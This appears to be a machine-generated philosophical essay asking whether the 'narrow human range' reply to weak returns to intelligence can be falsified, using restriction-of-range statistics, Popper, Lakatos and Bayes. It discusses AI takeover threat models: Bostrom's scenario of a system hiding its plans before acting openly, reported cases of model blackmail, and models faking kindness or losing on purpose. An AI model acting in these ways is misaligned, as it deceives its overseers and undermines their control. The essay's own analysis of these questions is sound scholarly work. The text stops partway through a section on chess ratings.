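# Can the narrow-human-range reply to weak returns to intelligence be falsified?

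## The objection, the reply and the complaint about evidence

The narrow-range reply belongs to the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take control of the world from humanity. Sceptics observe that the cleverest people do not run the world and infer that extra intelligence brings little power. Defenders of the view that it brings much power reply that people differ so little in intelligence that comparing them could hardly reveal its effect. The reply may well be right, but it seems to make the defenders' view impossible to refute with evidence about people.

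The dispute goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, and argues that it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against everyone else's resistance. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which reconstructs the book's argument premise by premise, similarly describes this advantage as a position in which no power on Earth, alone or with others, could stop the system.

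*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on takeover, lists six "superpowers" that he thought would matter: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. To have the hacking superpower, for example, a system would have to beat all human hackers together, along with whatever software they can bring. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, the improvement accelerates, the system conceals its plans while it prepares, and then it acts openly. The scenario depends on a large lead in intelligence producing a large lead in power.

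### Weak returns among people

Returns to intelligence are how much more of some outcome, such as money, wins or power, an agent gets for being more intelligent, other things equal. The term is used as in economics, where returns to schooling are how much more a person earns for each additional year of it. A return curve plots the outcome against ability. The objection from weak returns is that this curve looks rather flat among people.

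Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed evidence for weak returns to intelligence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). Her most concrete item concerns people with an IQ of 130. That is two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average of 100, and only about one person in 44 scores that high. Grace very roughly estimates that these people earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a sizeable advantage but nowhere near enough to give them power over others.

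Elected representatives are also cleverer than average, but Grace describes the difference as a slightly shifted curve. Mensa, the society for people with very high test scores, isn't a major force in the world. She also notices that many people who become rich or famous through cleverness do so by displaying it, as comedians and songwriters do, and that scientists and engineers, who use it to make choices about the world, become rich or famous less often.

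These items vary in quality. The income figure is imprecise, since the top of its range is three times the bottom. The remark about Mensa is an impression, and Mensa's members don't pool their efforts to seek power, so the club is a poor test of what cleverness could do for someone seeking it. Grace herself says the pattern among comedians and engineers may be due to which professions happen to have winner-takes-all markets.

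The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give firmer numbers in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They use data from a paper by Dal Bó and colleagues on the annual earnings of men in various elite occupations and their average scores on the cognitive ability test that the Swedish army gave its recruits.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
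|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors outscore the chiefs of the largest firms by about a third of a standard deviation, and the chiefs earn three times as much. If skill at processing information were the key to leading a company or a country, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent of the distribution, about three standard deviations up. The average chief of a large firm has a score that roughly one man in five could match. (Barak and Edelman put this down to the unpredictability of the distant future, which blunts anyone's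 advantage in planning for it.)

But comparing occupations is an unreliable way to estimate a return curve. Medical schools select heavily on exam results and boards of directors don't, so the doctors' high scores may reflect admissions more than the value of those scores in the job. Within a single occupation, the pattern reverses. Among the chief executives, score and pay both rise with the size of the firm, and pay nearly triples over less than half a standard deviation in score. This doesn't prove that the extra intelligence earned the extra money, but someone could try to argue for strong returns from three rows of the same table.

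Still, none of this looks like domination. The sceptic only needs to claim that being one or two standard deviations more intelligent than other people does not give someone control over them, which is plainly true.

### The scale from mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew the usual picture of this reply in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. In everyday life, he wrote, the scale of intelligence appears to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top. He then redrew the scale as a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and the rest of the line, to the right, empty.

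He put the two men side by side because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to the same design. He thought a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. He extended the line because the human brain is poorly suited to abstract work. It evolved for hunting and arguing over food, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

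At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky that the drawing seemed wrong to him and that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky put the disagreement down to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized minds, though he admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. The essay gives no measurement of how far apart the marks should be. The two men may not have disagreed about any fact. Einstein's brain was built much like anyone else's but his physics was exceptional, so where he belongs depends on whether the line is a scale of brain designs or of achievements.

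Yudkowsky meant his drawing to stretch readers' idea of what a mind could be, and it needs one more step to answer the objection from weak returns. If Einstein and the village idiot are close in intelligence, comparing their fortunes covers only a tiny gap, and a tiny gap may make little difference to fortune however much intelligence matters. Grace states roughly this reply as something an opponent might say to her list, and rejects it because human chess players differ so widely in skill.

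*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that Einstein is probably closer in intelligence to the village idiot than to a superintelligence. This comparison depends mainly on the size of the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Anyone can study a mouse or a chimpanzee, but nobody could study a superintelligence when Bostrom wrote, so he had to argue for the size of that gap from the advantages of digital hardware and software. For instance, a program can be copied and edited, and its owners can add memory and processing power.

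Defenders have since used the reply in debate. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, responded in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that there is little reason to expect the gap between advanced AI and humans to resemble the one between Einstein and a median human. It argued that a single round of random genetic shuffling can produce an Einstein, so engineers working deliberately should manage a good deal more.

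MIRI also quantified one part of the gap, thinking speed. Bostrom had noted that a millionfold speed-up over the human brain is physically possible. At that rate, an artificial scientist would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. This is an estimate of what physics permits, not a forecast, and MIRI concedes in a note that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the time needed to build it may limit progress. But the example shows what defenders mean when they call the human range narrow, since no person thinks a million times faster than another.

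### The statistics of a narrow range

The reply draws on an established statistical effect called restriction of range, in which a correlation looks weaker when the sample varies little on one of the variables. Suppose a university admits only applicants with high test scores. Those scores will predict the admitted students' grades rather badly, even though nothing is wrong with the test, because the students' scores are too similar for the remaining differences to stand out against everything else that affects grades.

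The size of the effect is easy to work out if the outcome rises in a straight line with ability and the random scatter around the line is equally wide everywhere. Let *r* be the correlation over the full range, and measure ability and outcome in units of their full-range standard deviations. The slope of the line is then *r*, and the scatter has a variance of 1 − *r*². Now take a sample in which ability varies less, and let *u* be the restricted spread divided by the full spread. Ability used to contribute *r*² to the variance of the outcome and now contributes only *r*²*u*², while the scatter contributes as much as before. The new correlation, *r*′, is the spread in the outcome that ability supplies divided by the outcome's total spread:

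*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose the correlation between intelligence and power across all the minds in question is 0.8, a very strong correlation, and humans cover a fifth of the spread, so *u* is 0.2. The numerator is then 0.16 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.0256), or about 0.62, which makes the correlation among humans about 0.26. The drop is even larger in terms of variance, because intelligence accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in power over the full range but under 7 per cent among humans. A researcher who studied only humans would conclude that intelligence has a minor influence on power, and would be badly wrong about the full range.

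The logic of the reply is sound, as far as it goes, but nobody knows *u*. An admissions office can look up the spread of scores among all its applicants, but nobody can draw a comparable sample from all possible minds, and I made up the figure of 0.2 above to illustrate the arithmetic. Human data can't settle the value either. A correlation of 0.26 among people fits a full-range correlation of 0.8 with *u* at 0.2, a full-range correlation of 0.5 with *u* at 0.46, or a full-range correlation of 0.26 with no restriction, all equally well. People on both sides can therefore accept every human statistic and still disagree about which of these cases is true.

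Restriction of range also leaves the slope of the line unchanged. In the worked case, an additional unit of ability is worth 0.8 units of the outcome in the narrow sample, as in the wide one, and only the correlation falls. Grace's income figure is a slope (dollars per thirty points of IQ), so the narrowness of the human range can't be the reason it is small. A defender who accepts the figure can argue either that a superintelligence would be very much further along the same line or that the line bends upwards somewhere above Einstein. The statistics help with the claim about distance, at least by explaining why a real effect might be hard to see. They don't support the claim about a bend, because the formula assumes that the line is straight.

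On either view, extra ability helps only where there is headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Grace points out that headroom varies a great deal. Tic-tac-toe has none, and she guesses that forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be. Chaos limits weather forecasting, so a far better forecaster might not see much further ahead than people do now. She expects more headroom where people use clumsy methods, as they do in mental arithmetic, and where the speed of thinking is the bottleneck. In contests, she adds, an edge over the opponent stays valuable however good both sides become, but the winner can't gain more than the existing prize. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that would matter, but calls it an open question.

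A narrow human range is no evidence that there is much room above it. People might be clustered in the middle of a long scale or just below its top, and comparisons between people would look much the same in either case.

### The complaint

A bolder defender might hold that intelligence becomes decisive only somewhere above the best human. That defender would expect flat returns to intelligence among people, but could also treat steep returns as support. If the chiefs of large Swedish firms had turned out to average three standard deviations above the mean, believers in a decisive advantage would surely have cited it. The complaint about evidence is that no pattern in the human data can count against the claim, because every decisive effect would lie above the observed range.

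No critic appears to have made this complaint in print against the range reply itself. It combines more general charges that critics have made against other parts of the case for AI risk.

The complaint closest in form to this one comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticize Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, particularly its thesis that AI systems trained by methods like the present ones will end up with alien goals. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and no testable ones about earlier systems. One can make the same charge against the narrow-human-range reply by substituting power for goals and human beings for earlier systems. Barnett and colleagues did not do so, and much of the evidence they say their opponents ignore,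 such as the mostly harmless conduct of today's chatbots, has no bearing on the returns to intelligence.

*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different complaint, which is that Bostrom's book lists so many separate routes to catastrophe that a critic who rules out one still faces the next. A commenter responded that aeroplanes can also fail in many ways, and asked whether that made safety engineering an unfalsifiable theory. This is a good answer to the post, but it wouldn't help a defender of the range reply, whose difficulty is that the one effect in question lies outside the range of human data.

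Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, criticizes the graph because he denies that intelligence is a single dimension. He also thinks the idea of a superhuman takeover rests on assumptions without evidence, which makes it more like a religious belief. If he is right about the dimensions, there is no single human range that could be narrow or wide. That would be a serious fault in the reply, but a different one from being untestable.

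Of the critics, Davis came closest to addressing the reply itself, and he granted its premise. He called it "true and important" that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between man and mouse. But he doubted that this showed how much power a superintelligence would have. He read Bostrom as expecting a superintelligence to stand to humans as humans stand to mice, and asked whether it might instead stand to them as an elephant stands to a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but little or no dominion over them, and the long growth in brain size before humans gave no animal anything like human power.

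Davis offered evidence from outside the human range rather than complaining that evidence was scarce. MIRI replied that Bostrom's routes to superintelligence have little in common with the neurological differences among mammals and would be hard for evolution to find, so the gap between elephants and mice is not especially informative about the gap between AI and humans. This is a fair point about elephants, but it repeats the narrow-human-range reply by setting animals aside on much the same ground as people, and it leaves even fewer observations that could count against the claim.

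## What "unfalsifiable" means, and which versions of the reply it fits

The word "unfalsifiable" can mean that no possible observation would conflict with a claim, that nobody could make such an observation until it was too late to matter, or that a claim and its rival lead people to expect the same observations. A critic of the narrow-range reply could mean any of these, and some versions of the reply have only one of these faults.

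### Three meanings of the word

The strict meaning of "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it implied that starlight bends by a definite amount as it passes the sun, so photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it. He contrasted it with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced a great deal of behaviour to feelings of inferiority. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another jumps in to save the child, a follower of Adler can say that both felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper considered it a weakness that the theory could explain both men so easily.

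By Popper's logical standard, a theory is falsifiable if some describable observation would contradict it, however expensive or dangerous that observation would be to make. The claim that any superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage meets this standard. We would know it was false if engineers built a system that outperformed humans in virtually every domain, the system tried to take over the world, and an alliance of governments defeated it.

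Each superpower on Bostrom's list means outdoing the rest of civilisation combined, so a system with all six would win more or less by definition, and nothing could refute the claim that it would. But the claim that greater intelligence would ever bring a system to that point could turn out to be wrong.

A claim can be falsifiable in Popper's sense and still be untestable in advance, when the event people are worried about is the only thing that would settle it.

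A claim can also be indistinguishable from a rival, at least for a while. If the Earth goes round the sun, as Copernicus said, the nearer stars should appear to shift a little over the year, an effect called parallax. Nobody could see any shift, and Copernicus answered that the stars were too far away for it to show. *Falsificationism Unfalsified*, a defence of Popper's method against a critic, says that nobody at the time could falsify either his theory or its rival on the points where they disagreed. No one knew how far away the stars were, so astronomers had no reason to prefer the older, shorter estimate just because it came first.

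The range reply has much the same form as Copernicus's explanation for why no one had seen stellar parallax. He said that the parallax was real but the stars were too distant for anyone to see it. Defenders of the range reply say that the effect of intelligence is real but people are too similar for it to show. Copernicus was right, but Friedrich Bessel didn't publish a convincing measurement of parallax until 1838, nearly three hundred years after Copernicus's book.

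### A constant slope or a threshold

How far the range reply deserves the complaint depends on what its defenders think the return curve looks like.

On the constant-slope version, each extra unit of intelligence brings about the same extra power all the way along the scale, and people differ by only a few units. This version makes a prediction about people, which is that the slope among them is above zero. A narrow range makes the slope harder to detect, but researchers can make up for that with a larger sample. The restriction-of-range example produced a correlation of 0.26 among humans, and a study with about 114 people would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. If the correlation were only 0.05, the study would need about 3,100 people, and at 0.01 it would need about 78,500. Those are large studies but not impossible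 ones, since a country that tests all its recruits soon has records for more men than that. (Such a study would still have to deal with the fact that clever people may also have richer parents.)

If a very large and careful study found no slope, or a negative one, that would be strong evidence against the constant-slope version. So this version is falsifiable in Popper's sense, and people can test it without building anything dangerous.

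Passing the test wouldn't settle the argument, though, because the sceptic also expects a small positive slope, such as the one in Grace's income figures. The two sides disagree about how far along the line a superintelligence would be, and human data can't settle that. Human data could therefore falsify the constant-slope version but can't distinguish it from its main rival.

It also needs an enormous increase in intelligence to produce anything like domination. Grace's estimate is between $200 and about $617 a year for each IQ point. At that rate, a mind would need between 1.6 million and 5 million more points to earn an extra $1 billion a year, and many companies earn more than that without dominating the world. IQ has no meaning at such scores, so the calculation only illustrates how much further than humans a mind would have to go. A defender would do better to claim that each point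 adds a fixed percentage to income, since percentages compound, but that changes the curve from linear to exponential.

The threshold version is the bolder defender's view that returns become large only somewhere above the best human. Because all people fall below that threshold, this view implies nothing about the slope among them.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues stated this version clearly. The commenter wrote that early members of the genus *Homo* were more intelligent than other animals but not more powerful than all of them together, until one further jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* spread havoc across the globe. AI might reach a similar tipping point, after which people would very suddenly be unable to fight back. The commenter also agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody should expect to know where the point of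 no return is, so people should stop well before it.

This is sensible advice about caution, but nobody can disprove a threshold that nobody can locate. "There is some level of intelligence above which a system could take over the world" has the same logical form as "there is a white raven somewhere". One white raven would prove it, but finding only black ones can't refute it, because a white one may be somewhere nobody has looked. Popper recognised that statements of this form, which assert only that something exists, are not falsifiable. If a system twice as good as the best human at everything that matters tried to gain power and failed, someone who had named no level could say that the threshold must be higher.

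Defenders of the threshold version can fix this by naming a threshold. They might say that any system able to beat the best human teams at forecasting, persuasion and hacking would, if it tried, control more wealth than any government within five years. That prediction is rash and probably wrong, but it could be shown to be wrong. The threshold version is unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify where the threshold is. The idea of a threshold is still reasonable, since water at ordinary pressure boils at 100°C even though lukewarm water shows no sign that it will.

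### Patches that predict something new

Popper's standard doesn't settle whether the range reply is an honest correction or an excuse. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, had a better way to decide. He observed that scientists rarely abandon a good theory at the first result that conflicts with it. They add an assumption to protect it, and they are often right to.

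His approach is easiest to see in the history of astronomy. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus kept straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity implied. Urbain Le Verrier protected the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated where it should be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury strayed too, and Le Verrier again protected Newton's theory by supposing an unknown planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it didn't exist, and Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

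Lakatos called a series of changes to a theory progressive if the changes predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if the changes only accommodate contrary evidence. The same kind of change can turn out either way, and only later observations show which. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and astronomers then found Neptune. He later proposed another to explain Mercury's orbit, but it was never found.

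Yudkowsky had drawn his long line by 2006, well before Grace made her list or Barak and Edelman used the Swedish scores to criticise the case for AI takeover. He can't have invented it to get round their figures, which counts in the range reply's favour. The constant-slope version is also a patch like Neptune, because it makes a new prediction that other people can check. If people are too similar for the effect to show, the effect should become plainer as the comparison widens, and a defender can say roughly how much plainer. A machine whose lead over a human is larger than the gap between any two humans should win more often and by wider margins in whatever contest is at issue.

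The threshold version explains why the human data are flat, but it has no further consequences to test until someone states the level. MIRI's answer to Davis about elephants had a similar weakness, though MIRI had decent reasons for setting them aside. Astronomers who rejected a bad measurement of parallax would also have had decent reasons, and *Falsificationism Unfalsified* is right that good criticism of a test isn't an evasion. The paper would even allow Copernicus to move the stars ten times further away if better instruments still found no shift. He could surely do that once or twice. But someone who rejects the evidence from people and then from elephants should at some point say which comparison would count, and agree to concede if the result goes against them.

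### What the reply costs its defenders

Falsifiability is a yes-or-no property, but evidence usually comes in degrees. The philosopher John Norton complains in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that people use falsifiability to separate science from pseudoscience in one step, when the ways evidence supports a theory are too complicated for that. A commenter on *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* argued that even if Bostrom's case were unfalsifiable, one could in principle produce enough evidence against it. So it helps to state the range reply in terms of probabilities.

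Let *C* be the claim that a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and let *W* be the observation that returns to intelligence are weak among people. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of *C* once someone has observed *W*:

P(*C* | *W*) = P(*W* | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(*W* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*W* | not *C*) P(not *C*)]

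Suppose someone starts out undecided, with P(*C*) at 0.5, and gives weak human returns a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the bottom is 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.5. The sceptic's objection therefore lowers the probability of the claim substantially, from 0.5 to 0.2.

The range reply raises the first of those two figures, P(*W* | *C*). If people differ very little in intelligence, we should expect weak returns among them even if the claim is true. If P(*W* | *C*) rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the fraction becomes 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so weak returns no longer count against the claim.

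But if weak human returns have a probability of 0.8 whether or not the claim is true, strong returns have a probability of 0.2 either way, so neither result would be evidence for or against the claim.

| Probability of weak human returns if the claim is true | Claim after weak returns | Claim after strong returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no range reply) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 (a partial range reply) | 0.38 | 0.71 |
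| 0.8 (a complete range reply) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*In every row, the claim starts at 0.5 and weak human returns have a probability of 0.8 if it is false. The figures are made up.*

Someone who gives the complete reply can no longer cite Newton or John von Neumann as evidence of how much power intelligence brings, though defenders don't always seem to notice this. If people differ too little in intelligence for us to learn anything when clever people fail to take charge, they also differ too little for us to learn anything when a clever person does something extraordinary. Under any set of probabilities, if weak returns would leave the claim that intelligence brings great power exactly as likely as before, so would strong returns.

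Someone who gives the range reply can still use geniuses as evidence for some claims. MIRI's remark that ordinary genetic shuffling can produce an Einstein was about how easily small changes in a brain can improve its abilities, not about how much power those abilities then bring, so MIRI could give the range reply and still make that remark.

The bottom row of the table shows the threshold version in numbers. This version implies nothing about returns to intelligence among humans, so evidence about those returns can't count for or against it. The constant-slope version belongs in a higher row, and which one depends on how narrow the human range is. I think the partial reply in the middle row is the most honest use of the idea, or at least the one that needs the fewest strong assumptions. On this reply, weak human returns are some evidence against a decisive advantage, but much weaker evidence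 than they appear.

### The essay from Mechanize

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, made the best-known recent charge of unfalsifiability in this area in an essay published on the company's website in November 2025. They were criticizing claims about AI's motives, so their charge needs checking before anyone applies it to claims about power.

Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask only for a theory with some evidence behind it and testable predictions about earlier systems. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six sorts of misbehaviour by existing models, which they take as evidence of alien drives. One model resorted to blackmail, for instance, and another called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that the vices on the list are all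 human ones, and that Hitler was a person.

Barnett and colleagues are more worried by how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence against their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's good behavior reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They accuse the two men of a long habit of saying, after each surprise, that their theory had been compatible with it all along.

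In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. objects to the essay on the grounds that no known model can take over or survive without people. A model that would gain nothing from trying to take over may not try, whatever its motives. This is a fair objection about motives, and it also applies to returns. The lack of an AI takeover so far is not evidence that returns are weak, because believers in strong returns and sceptics both expected that current and past models would not take over.

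The standard applies rather well to returns to intelligence, and in one way better than it applies to motives. A deceptive model could fake kindness, or hide its ability by losing on purpose, but it couldn't fake the ability to win a fair contest. A good result in such a contest is therefore direct evidence of ability, whereas kind behavior isn't direct evidence of kind motives.

The constant-slope version meets the standard. It implies that systems a little better than people should do a little better in contests for money, influence or wins, and that much better systems should do much better. These are the kind of predictions about earlier systems that Barnett and colleagues ask for. The threshold version meets the standard only if its defender sets the threshold low enough for some system short of a full superintelligence to cross it.

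Another commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' piece thought the whole demand was misguided. This commenter wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical ones, because there are good reasons to think that the dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. The commenter thought it silly to respond to such an argument by saying there is no empirical evidence.

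This is right for some arguments. If a person can devise a strategy for a model to deceive its trainers, and current models can't, that is some reason to worry about models cleverer than the person. But the conclusion of a logical argument is only as well supported as its premises, and "much more intelligence brings much more power" is a premise about how the world works. It follows from the definition of intelligence only if we define intelligence as the ability to get one's way, and then the open question is whether anyone can build much more of it.

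### Whether the fault is mutual

Defenders of the case for AI risk have a good counter-charge. They say that falsifiability is a relation between two rival claims. If a believer and a sceptic expect exactly the same observations until the day of a takeover, no observation before that day can refute either of them. The sceptic therefore can't argue "your view is unfalsifiable, so mine is true", because the believer could make the same argument against the sceptic.

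Others in the same debate object that this isn't what the word means. Under the ordinary definition, a claim is falsifiable if some test could contradict it, whether or not anyone mentions a rival claim. For example, looking up could refute "the sky is green" or "the sky is not green", but nothing could refute "the sky is either green or not green".

The two camps are talking about different properties, and each is right about its own. If one claim is indistinguishable from a rival, the rival is also indistinguishable from it. But a claim can be irrefutable in Popper's sense while its denial is refutable. For example, "there is a white raven" is irrefutable, but a single white raven would refute "there are no white ravens". Similarly, nothing could refute the threshold version if it doesn't state a level, but a single takeover by intelligence alone would refute its denial, the claim that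 no level of intelligence would be enough.

It doesn't follow that the denial is more likely to be true. Present evidence may not distinguish the two, and this logical advantage only makes testing more convenient. Cosmology offers an example of a true claim that can't be tested. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried the distant galaxies out of sight, and any astronomers alive then will see a single galaxy surrounded by darkness. If one of them suggests that there are billions of others, they will be right, but no one will ever be able to check.

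A claim that is hard to check may well be true, but great confidence in it is more suspicious. If no observation so far is any more likely under the threshold version than under its denial, then observation can't have raised anyone's probability for it, and the confidence must come from starting assumptions or from argument. Someone who starts at 0.5 should still be at about 0.5 unless the arguments are very good. A sceptic who moves from 0.5 to 0.01 needs very good arguments too.

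People can also use falsifiability to judge whom to trust. Fortune-tellers, for example, avoid claims that a client could soon check. When people can't investigate a question themselves, it is reasonable for them to prefer someone who makes bets and names dates. But this is a judgement about character, and an evasive person can still be defending a true theory.

### Evidence that comes too late

Even a claim that meets all of Popper's requirements may be no use as a guide to action if the disaster happens at the same time as the test. Barnett and colleagues quote a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, from an "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the "before", but the ideas have to work in the "after" on the first try. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about how to give an AI the right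 goals, but their point applies equally to how powerful an AI could be, since the direct test of whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity is a fight that humanity would lose if the answer were yes.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) works out the difficulty in most detail. It considers the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and takes no position on whether this is true. It says that people shouldn't test such a hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence usually requires building more powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger exists.

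The alternative is theory, and Kovarik and colleagues set out what a useful theoretical model would have to contain. A crude model is enough to judge the argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, but it must include a moving Moon. A model of extinction by AI needs many more parts. It has to allow for human extinction, an environment that the AI can take apart, and some way for the AI to get around its restrictions, for instance through other agents who react to what it does. For a rigorous result, it also has to be simple enough for experts to find the near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Each added part makes the model harder to solve, so there may be no model that is both relevant and solvable. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, whether or not it is real, might be invisible to existing scientific methods.

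One of their conditions, which matters for finding a harmless substitute for the dangerous experiment, is that a model's designer must at least have tried to represent the thing being studied. In their example, the rules of chess are a fine model of chess, but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

Kovarik and colleagues' pessimism applies only partly to returns. They assume an AI capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and set aside whether any real system could be like that, so they take for granted much of what the sceptic about returns disputes. They also allow that researchers might split the risk into separate, manageable problems. Working out how much power a given gain in ability brings looks like one of the more manageable ones, because people can measure it at many levels of ability and stop well before the top.

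People learned that a large nuclear war would be a catastrophe without having one. They exploded single bombs in deserts, measured the effects and multiplied. This method works if the effect of many bombs is roughly predictable from the effect of one. On the constant-slope version, the returns to intelligence are predictable in the same way, so testing a series of modest systems would show what to expect from stronger ones. On the threshold version they aren't, and the results of the last harmless test could look much like those of the first.

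Barnett and colleagues expect the modest systems to be informative. They deny there will be a sharp line between before and after, because there is a long continuum between agents with no power and agents that could easily take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could switch it off like a tool but it couldn't wipe out humanity either. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them.

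A continuum can still contain a threshold, and a decisive strategic advantage is one, since an actor either can or can't overcome everyone else. Gradual growth provides a record of strength along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once they mature, whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. But slow growth would obviously help with the narrower question of how strong the dragons are, because their keepers could measure the flame every year.

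Whether the measurements come in time depends on how fast the systems improve and whether anybody takes the measurements. Two people discussing the essay by Barnett and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to arrange a bet about the dangers of AI. The more worried one pointed out that an ordinary bet was no use, because the winnings would be worthless after "crazy AI stuff" had happened. Under the proposed alternative, the worried one would receive $1,000 in 2026 and pay back $2,000 plus interest in 2035 if the world was still normal. The other calculated that, given stock market growth and a one-in-four chance of not being paid, the return would have to be at least 2.56 times the stake. A bet like this makes both sides put a number on their beliefs, which most participants in the debate haven't done, but they can't use it to find out who is right before the money is due.

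### Whether "returns are weak" is falsifiable

The sceptic's claim that returns to intelligence stay weak however far it increases is a conjecture about minds that nobody has observed, just as the believer's claim is. Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own conjectures too. Sceptics sometimes write as if their view were the default until somebody refutes it, but nothing in Popper supports this.

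The sceptic's boldest conjecture is that no amount of intelligence would let one system overcome everyone else. This is falsifiable in Popper's sense, but only a takeover would refute it, so it is no more testable in advance than the believer's claim. A more moderate sceptic says that returns above the human range will be about as weak as returns within it. This hypothesis is much better because any system that is clearly superhuman at something can provide evidence against it.

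The moderate sceptic and the defender of the constant-slope range reply both say that returns to intelligence have the same slope above the human range as within it. Both would be wrong if machines gained far more from each step in ability than people do, or if they gained less and less from each step. Only a believer in a threshold would have expected the first result.

The sceptic can also protect his view from evidence. When a program beats every human at a board game, he can say that a board game isn't the real world. When an AI system persuades people better than professionals do, he can say that persuasion isn't power. If a system became very rich, he could credit its owners' capital and the number of computers it ran on. Each answer might be right. But a sceptic who gives all of them, and never says which success would change his mind, keeps putting the required evidence out of reach,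 which is what he objects to in his opponents.

Some sceptics have avoided this by giving a reason to expect weak returns. Barak and Edelman, for instance, argue that the distant future is too unpredictable. If they are right, AI systems' lead over people should be large in tasks that finish quickly and should shrink as tasks depend on events further ahead. If AI systems kept a large lead in long, unpredictable tasks, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

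## Whether the human range is narrow, and on what scale

The range reply assumes that people differ very little in intelligence. Because this assumption is about people, we can examine it without waiting for a superintelligence. Chess ratings suggest that it is false. Some recent AI results seem to support it, since machines have gone from middling to the best human performance within a couple of years. But intelligence has no agreed unit, and without one "very little" has no clear meaning.

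### The gap between chess players

Grace bases her answer to the range reply on chess, where she says that about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. The difference between two ratings, *D*, gives the stronger player's expected score, which is the share of points that player should win if a draw counts as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

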